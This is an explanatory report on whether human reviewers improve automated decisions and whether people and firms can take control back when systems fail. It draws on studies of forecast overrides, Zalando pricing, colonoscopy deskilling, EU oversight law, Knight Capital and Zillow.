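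Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele later ran another trial at a chain selling spare parts. This time merchants could change the demand forecast, which the algorithm then used to calculate stock levels. According to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, this raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

The two trials don't prove that people should correct a system's inputs rather than its decisions, because they also differed in the decisions they covered. The idea does fit the earlier example of the stock order, in which the manager could sensibly dispute only the inputs. The trials' results agree more clearly on where people help. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix to "Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs"* reports that the merchants' changes cut the average squared forecast error for new products by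 about 60%, from 5.98 to 2.35 on the scale used. For established products, the error hardly moved, from 2.26 to 2.25. The fifth of products with the highest margins supplied about 97% of the net gain in profit, and for some low-margin products the merchants' changes reduced profit.

### Price overrides at Zalando

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms set discounts and category managers can replace them with larger ones. These managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it shows up in sales. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can set a different one in each.

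*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked overrides for randomly chosen groups of products without telling the managers. The first covered about 33,000 products whose overrides ranked in the worse half according to the company's own forecasts. Blocking those overrides raised profit, even though the products sold 65% fewer units at the higher prices.

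The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked every override, which had no significant effect on profit. When the researchers divided the overrides by predicted quality, they found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise profit, but that result could have been due to chance.

The managers' decisions therefore helped only some of the time, and Zalando could partly predict which ones would be profitable. But the experiments lasted only 15 and 13 days, so they could understate the value of those decisions. A discount that loses money this week may clear stock that would need a bigger discount at the end of the season. Several of the researchers also worked for Zalando.

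### Which forecast adjustments add accuracy

Many companies let planners adjust the demand forecasts their software produces. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with what customers bought. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

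*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the same companies, suggests why. Planners risk trouble with senior managers if a large change goes wrong, so they tend to make one only when they have a good reason, such as reliable news of a coming event. They seemed to make many small changes mainly to show that they were still doing their job. Upward changes often reflected the hopes of the sales and marketing departments, and at the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of them were in the wrong direction. For example, if the software predicts sales of 600, the planner raises this to 650 and customers buy 580, the error grows from 20 to 70.

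At those three companies, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. If the planners had made only downward adjustments, the reduction would have been more than 20 points. At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but the planners were estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out. That estimate can be a sensible basis for an order even when it is a poor forecast of sales.

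The newest evidence is less favourable to the planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half the products. Planners showed little sign of making good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

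### How much a reviewer has to know

Knowing something extra is not always enough, because people's adjustments also contain errors of their own. Suppose a forecast is always wrong by 20 units, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and a manager moves it by 10. If the manager picks the right direction, the error falls to 10. Otherwise it rises to 30. Large errors are usually more costly than small ones, so a common measure is the average squared error. The original squared error is 400, and the manager's is either 100 or 900. If *p* is the chance of picking the right direction, the manager breaks even when

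100*p* + 900(1 − *p*) = 400, so *p* = 0.625.

A manager who is right 55% of the time does know something, but still makes the forecasts worse by this measure.

Kesavan and colleagues express the same condition in terms of variance. Write *ε* for the software's error and *η* for the person's adjustment. The variance of the final error is

var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

The adjustment adds its own variance, so it helps only if it tends to offset the software's error by enough to cancel more variance than it adds. In the trial, adjustments added 2,361 units of variance and cancelled 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. Merchants with weaker information could have made just as many changes of the same size and increased the error.

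Reviewers may also prevent rare disasters that anyone could spot without inside knowledge. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000. A trial may run for months without such a failure, so its average result can understate the value of someone who can stop the system. However, simple upper and lower price limits would also have caught both mistakes, without relying on a reviewer's attention.

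### Losing trust in a machine after it errs

Reviewers may reject good advice because they have seen the machine make a mistake. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments in which participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

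This reaction, known as algorithm aversion, leads to more mistakes when the alternative is worse. If a person stops using a system that errs in 10% of cases and then errs in 20% of cases alone, the number of mistakes doubles. Some of Zalando's category managers told the researchers that they distrusted the pricing algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked.

More recent work suggests that people do not always stop using an algorithm after seeing it make errors. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examined three studies that had recorded every decision. Participants gradually came to follow an AI that performed better than they did, provided they had informative signals about when it was right. Most of the British business leaders in Confluent's survey doubted themselves when AI disagreed with them,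 which is closer to the opposite of algorithm aversion.

These findings do not settle whether the 2015 result holds for current models. Berger's three studies used systems from 2023 or earlier, and a survey answer is different from a choice with money at stake. Aversion probably depends on what people expect, and someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years has already seen it make mistakes and kept using it.

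### Paying less attention to a better machine

In Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, the recruiters who did worse with a better AI also spent less time and effort on each application and more readily accepted its choice. Recruiters with the weaker AI stayed more alert and learned to work with it. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

Later research supports part of this. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, which repeatedly ask permission to continue. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The same paper cites research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and probably work in most cases.

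People do not generally seem to do worse with a better AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), access to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised people's performance by 16 percentage points on average, while the stronger GPT-4o raised it by 24. The gap between the models was much larger when they worked alone, so people got only part of the stronger model's advantage. However, the participants were solving problems with an assistant rather than checking its finished decisions, and both models are far weaker than those of late 2026.

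### People with AI against the better of the two alone

Many studies compare people who have AI with people who do not. A firm deciding whether to keep a reviewer also needs to know how the AI would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same with studies of generative AI, nearly all of them new.

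Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of results. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers included | 74 | 420 |
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

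The result has held. On average, AI makes people better at a task, but people with AI do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that the outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

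One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. The AI was right 73% of the time on both of these tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | At least one right, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

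The last column gives the calculated score of someone who always knew whether to believe the AI or themselves. People came close to that score on the bird task, but on the review task they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

If so, reviewers will become less useful as AI improves, at least in tasks like these, where the person and the AI see the same material. A car-parts buyer who has just talked to a supplier may know something the AI does not, and the experiments do not show how much such knowledge helps.

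The averages are limited evidence about human review for other reasons too. The comparison uses the better of the two, which is known only after the results are in, while a firm often has to choose beforehand. Using the higher of two uncertain scores also sets the standard slightly too high. Results varied greatly between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the AI alone. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers for that analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step.

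Berger and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the 2024 result. Only ten of the 74 papers included any participants who were told the right answer after each decision, so most people could not learn how much to trust the AI. With this feedback, people using AI seemed to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12, compared with −0.17 without it). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study had assigned the feedback at random. Some recent experiments also differ from the average result. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, for example, people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone.

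### What EU law requires

European law has required human involvement in some automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit may have such effects. A firm can make these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

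The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a reviewer who does very little, since the article does not cover decisions that a person makes. European data protection authorities responded in guidance that the reviewer's involvement must be meaningful, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

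The ruling's test is how much influence the machine has, rather than whether a person signs at the end. The ruling did not define exactly how strongly a lender must rely on a score to meet that test. A lender's override rate would be useful evidence of its reliance, but not much evidence of whether its decisions are good.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further. It requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include software for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness, but not ordinary stock ordering. A separate article requires firms that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to apply to recruitment and credit systems from 2 August 2026, but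 EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

Of these demands, authority and competence clearly matter, because a reviewer who can't change a decision or is worse at the task than the machine is unlikely to improve it. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since the 2010 review of complacency and bias found that neither training nor instructions prevent that bias. Mitchell and colleagues note that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision.

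The field studies measured profit, forecast accuracy and how long workers stayed. None tested whether reviewers make decisions fairer. A reviewer might notice that a hiring system was rejecting people because of a disability, or might reject them for the same reason. Hoffman's results are a reason not to assume that managers' discretion helps, but they do not show how it affects discrimination.

### Whether required review protects people

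Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, officials and suppliers can blame the employee who approved the decision instead of the people who chose the system.

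Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. He was writing about governments, but his argument applies in much the same way to a bank or employer. If a reviewer has ten seconds per application and sees only the score, the firm can truthfully report that a person made every decision, but applicants are hardly better protected than they would be without the reviewer.

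The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that people in automated systems have several roles besides improving accuracy, including justifying decisions, treating those affected with dignity and being accountable for the result. An applicant who is denied a loan may want an explanation from a person who can change the outcome, even if that person usually agrees with the software.

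In an appeal, unlike a routine check, the applicant can also tell the reviewer things the software did not know, such as that a debt in the file belongs to someone else with the same name, or that a gap in employment was due to illness. Merchants' overrides helped when the merchants had this kind of extra information. The applicant also has a stronger reason to look for mistakes than an employee approving the hundredth file of the day.

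This is a good argument for a right to appeal, but a poor one for having somebody approve every decision. Appeals correct only the errors that people challenge. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals, even a perfect appeals process leaves 90% of those refusals in place. Applicants may not appeal because they don't know software made the decision, or because they assume it was right.

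## Can people and firms manage when the system is switched off?

Most people can still do a familiar task after losing the software that helped them, though some do it less well. People who learned the task with the software may never have fully mastered it. Firms vary more. Staff at one accounting firm could no longer carry out a process that software had automated. The trading firm Knight Capital needed about 45 minutes to stop a program that was ruining it. The property company Zillow closed an automated business and relied on an older one.

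Removing a system tests dependence more directly than counting how often people override it. But other things often change at the same time, and their effects can look like a loss of skill.

### Doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could measure how well doctors who now used it regularly found adenomas without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

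| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

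In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that this heavier workload might have lowered the detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The extra examinations partly replaced screening examinations that the study did not count, which weakens the objection about workload. A more serious possibility is that the patients changed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but people from a waiting list may differ in other ways.

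Another reason for doubt is that the rate on days with AI was also lower than before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. If the doctors had only come to rely on the AI, they should have done about as well with it as they did before it arrived.

The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* object that this drop was not statistically significant, but that is a poor argument against a loss of skill, because the study was too small to establish a drop of that size. However, doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, as before.

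A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the last was about the same as the first.

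The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian result's margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI had not helped these doctors, so they may not have relied on it much. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone, which would fit Osmani's idea of a change in habits. A doctor used to seeing suspicious spots marked may search less carefully on a day without the marks, then return to the old way of searching within weeks.

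### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, but someone who trains with AI from the start may never learn to work without it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls this "never-skilling" and distinguishes it from deskilling. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which someone learns a flawed method and believes it is correct. When a system fails, a person who once had a skill may recover it with practice, as many pilots do after a long absence, but someone who never had it needs a teacher. A firm that automated the work years ago may not have anyone who can teach it.

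*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

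From screen recordings, the researchers identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
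| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked for explanations scored much higher than those who handed the work to the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and people who are keen to understand things might have scored well anyway. Each row has only two to seven people, so the exact percentages mean little. The experiment covered only the first hour or so with a new tool, so it does not show whether the AI group would have caught up later.

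In the first early trial of this experiment, 35% of the group told to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers gave stricter warnings in the next trial, but a quarter of participants still used it. They were paid online workers with a reason to finish quickly, so they probably used AI more for convenience than because they couldn't do the work without it.

People who lose access to AI can do worse than people who never had it, even at something they learned at school. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some with AI and some without. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had never had it.

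That comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people with AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers. The rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. A second experiment tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% for the AI group against 77% for the group without it). People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI.

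The people who copied answers from the AI are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes. But they had not warmed up, whereas the group without AI had just solved 11 problems by themselves. Those who copied may also have been less willing to make an effort, since they skipped more problems and their pay did not depend on the answers.

Other experiments have found no harm, or even gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Those who had used an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to produce text lost their gains without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports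 that earlier AI use did no harm once the AI was unavailable, and that less educated participants kept some of their improvement. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but the study included only six doctors.

What people ask the AI to do probably explains much of the disagreement, but most of the evidence for this comes from people who chose for themselves how to use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign people to receive either answers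 or explanations, then test them again months later. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies so far do not establish a lasting decline after people lose the AI.

### Accountants who could not work without their software

A firm can lose a skill even when its employees are competent at the rest of their jobs. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose software had for years automated its clients' fixed-asset accounting, which covers things like vehicles and machinery. When the firm replaced this software with a less automated program, its accountants could not do this accounting.

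For example, if a client buys a van for $30,000 and expects it to last five years, the accountant might spread the cost evenly, at $6,000 a year. After three years the van is worth $12,000 in the accounts. If the client then sells it for $10,000, the accountant records a loss of $2,000. Software can calculate that loss without anyone thinking about the steps before it. One accountant told the researchers that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

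Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which the accountants and their managers became complacent as the accountants relied more on the software. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, made less effort to keep up their own knowledge and checked the results less carefully. Their skills then faded, which made them rely on the software even more. Neither the workers nor the managers necessarily noticed the loss, because the software kept producing correct accounts whether or not the accountants understood them.

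Managers who don't know that a skill has gone have no reason to plan for its absence. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examined both the loss and the recovery of skills at a firm that dropped its fixed-asset software. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the firm removed the software during a major reorganisation, and its clients had serious problems as a result. The accountants then had to relearn the process with a less automated program.

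The 2023 paper distinguishes between knowing the rules and knowing how to apply them, and a firm has to rebuild both. Staff can relearn the rules fairly quickly from a course or a manual. They need practice to apply them to cases such as a van that a client sold halfway through the year, and the less automated program at least gave them that practice.

This is a study of one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Some, especially any who joined later, may never have learned the process. The firm may also have been right to automate. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard. Years of savings could well outweigh one bad transition. There is no point in keeping up a skill that nobody will need again, but these accountants still needed theirs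 because they were responsible for the results.

### What remains after a failed AI system

A system can leave behind more than lost skill. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) lists six problems that may remain after an organisation withdraws a failed AI system, with a question to identify each.

| What remains | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Public distrust | Do people distrust the organisation even if the system never affected them? |
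| Unclear responsibility | Can the organisation name the person in charge of putting things right? |
| Lost skill | Could staff do the task competently today without the system? |
| Contaminated records | Do current files still contain the system's classifications? |
| Leftover procedures | Do staff still follow steps designed around the system's output? |
| Harm to individuals | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? |

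Suppose a bank withdraws a faulty system that scores borrowers. If the old scores stay in customers' files, they may influence the next loan decision, and the next system may learn from them. Deleting the scores does not correct the bank's procedure if staff still send every applicant from certain districts for extra checks.

Frimpong's evidence for these effects is uneven. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down applications containing the word "women's", but there is no independent account of how the company's recruiters worked afterwards. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence on them is inferred.

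The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better documented. The tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to select claims for fraud checks, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. According to the parliamentary inquiry, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and often demanded that they repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, and that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case shows how long repair can take, but not how much harm the algorithm did by itself, because officials and a harsh benefits law did much of the damage. Neither case provides a measure of whether staff had lost skill, so Frimpong relies on older research for that, including the 2018 fixed-asset study.

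Frimpong proposes a procedure for withdrawing a system, in which the organisation keeps the system's logs, checks its data and its staff's skills, lets people challenge past decisions and names someone responsible for the remaining problems. He doubts many firms would do this voluntarily, because they would be collecting evidence against themselves.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes to stop

Knight Capital was a large American firm that carried out share trades for brokers. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order.

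Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight stopped using some of the code for this, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg was supposed to count the shares it had traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software but did not retest Power Peg.

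In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the signal started Power Peg on the eighth server. It kept sending out small orders because it no longer registered when customers' orders were complete.

Staff had several chances to notice:

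- From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system emailed a group of employees about an error that mentioned Power Peg. It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived.
- At the opening, senior staff saw a large and growing position in one of the firm's accounts. That account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from.
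- The monitoring screen gave no automatic warning and did not display the account's limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

People therefore knew early that something was wrong, but not which program was causing it. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left its technology team to find the fault while trading continued. The team guessed that the new code was the cause and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse because orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

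In about 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff knew how to trade, but they tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the software, and meanwhile the losses grew beyond what the firm could afford. The equivalent of a pilot's memorized emergency steps would have been to disconnect the router from the market as soon as the unexplained position appeared. That would have interrupted service, but customers could have sent their orders to other firms, as Knight asked many of them to do that day.

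Stopping the software did not undo the trades. Exchanges cancelled trades in only a few of the stocks, and Knight had to get rid of the rest at a loss. It survived by raising $400 million from outside investors within days and merged with a rival the next year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that already required safeguards against this kind of failure.

### Zillow Offers: a bad forecast and a push to grow

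Zillow runs an American property website known for its automatic estimates of home values. In 2018 it began buying homes itself, under the name Zillow Offers. It used algorithms to help set its offers, repaired the homes and tried to resell them within months. To make money, it had to predict what each home would sell for after repairs.

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold about 3,000. On 2 November it announced it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it owned at the end of September, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, its chief executive, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

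The forecasts were wrong, but a loss of that size also depends on which owners accept the offers. Suppose two homes will each sell for $400,000, and the algorithm offers $380,000 for one and $420,000 for the other. The offers are right on average, but the owner with the high offer is more likely to accept, so the company tends to buy the homes it has overvalued. A careful buyer allows for this by bidding lower and buying fewer homes.

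Zillow's managers were trying to buy more homes. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that the company had raised its offers to catch up with its rival Opendoor and had limited its pricing staff's ability to question the algorithm. Zillow also bought homes faster than it could repair them, and in October it paused new purchases because of the backlog. Longer waits for repairs meant that Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead. Managers, rather than the algorithm, made these decisions, which increased the cost of each forecasting error.

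Opendoor faced the same market and kept buying, which suggests that Zillow's choices mattered. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market weakened, so better management might only have delayed Zillow's losses.

Zillow could stop buying homes based on price forecasts because it had another business. Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, brought in most of the company's revenue but lost money, while its website still earned a profit from estate agents who advertised there. Zillow could also keep showing price estimates to visitors on the website, where an error of $20,000 cost the company very little.

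### Stopping, substituting and repairing

Stopping a system, doing its work without it and repairing the harm it has done are separate abilities, and none of these firms had all three.

| Firm | Stopping the system | Doing the work without it | Repairing the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Easy: managers chose to replace it | Staff could not at first | Staff had to relearn the process while clients had problems |
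| Knight Capital | Took about 45 minutes | Impossible by hand, but customers could use other firms | Needed $400 million from investors |
| Zillow | Managers could halt new offers, but the firm had already agreed to buy about 8,200 more homes | Zillow did not try, and returned to its older business | Took months of selling homes, many at a loss |

To stop a system quickly, someone must have the authority and know which switch to use. They don't need to understand the fault or be able to do the system's work. For example, an employee with no trading experience could have disconnected Knight Capital's router.

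People and firms can sometimes manage without the old skill by turning to another firm, another part of the business or a simple rule. Clerks could not make 1,500 trades a second, but Knight's customers could use other trading firms. People would have struggled to predict house prices months ahead, as Zillow's algorithm did, but Zillow still had its website. A supermarket whose ordering software fails could repeat last week's order, which would be a worse decision than the software's but would keep food on the shelves for a few days.

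A firm with no fallback may also be slower to stop a system it suspects is faulty. Suppose a manager sees a strange result and thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $5 million. The expected cost of carrying on is $500,000. It makes sense to leave the system running if a shutdown would cost $1 million in lost business, but to stop at once and investigate if a simple fallback reduces that cost to $100,000. The fallback is useful even to a firm that has never had a serious failure.

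Repairing the harm depends on knowing who was harmed and how badly. Knight had a record of every trade, so it could calculate its losses and sell the shares. The Dutch authorities knew which families they had accused, but could not give them back the years they had lost. If the Polish doctors did find fewer adenomas on days without AI, nobody knows which patients had adenomas that were missed and should be called back.

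## What keeps people able to take control back?

To take control back from a machine, people need the skill to do its task, enough attention to notice a failure, the time and authority to act, and another way to get the work done. For fast failures, automatic limits are the most dependable protection because they work even when nobody is watching. The evidence for regular manual practice comes mainly from comparisons between pilots, while the evidence for emergency drills comes mainly from real outages. Sometimes letting the machine handle its own failures is safer.

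### Manual practice on ordinary flights

Practice maintains the skills people need to take control back. The best evidence is that airline pilots who had recently flown more by hand did better in simulators. No trial seems to have randomly assigned airline pilots to extra hand flying and tested them later, so nobody knows how much practice is enough.

The American and European regulators both encourage practicing manual flying on passenger flights, but they differ on who decides when to do it. The FAA asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals, and potentially entire flights, by hand at least periodically. The captain decides case by case. The guidance advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

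In its June 2025 bulletin, EASA instead wants each airline to assess the conditions beforehand and describe them in its manual. The factors it lists, including weather, traffic, workload and crew experience, are much the same as the FAA's. EASA also decided that the problem did not warrant a mandatory safety directive.

The FAA's approach probably produces more practice, since a captain can switch the autopilot off on a quiet, clear evening. EASA's approach gives more protection against a crew choosing a bad moment. The main drawback of either is extra work for the monitoring pilot. Pilots fly by hand so little now that the gain in practice could be large. If flying an arrival by hand from 10,000 feet takes about 15 minutes, doing it once a week would raise a pilot's hand flying from eight minutes a week to about 20.

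### The 2019 call for international rules

In August 2019 the United States, Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, to study pilots' dependence on automation. In their paper, *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, they proposed examining training and airline policies in a sample of countries, then working out whether international standards needed to change. They noted that ICAO's standards left out many of the manual flying exercises that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires in simulators.

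The four countries cited an update to the 2013 working group's report. The update found that manual flying errors contributed to 92% of the world's accidents related to flight path management from 2009 to 2016. Like the group's earlier percentages, this one does not apply to all accidents.

Other countries supported the proposal. ICAO's Technical Commission agreed that a review was needed and could lead to changes in the standards for pilot licences and aircraft operation, if there was money for it (ICAO, *Report of the Technical Commission on Agenda Item 30*, 2019). ICAO set up a panel on training and licensing, which met online twice in 2021 (ICAO, *Personnel training and licensing*).

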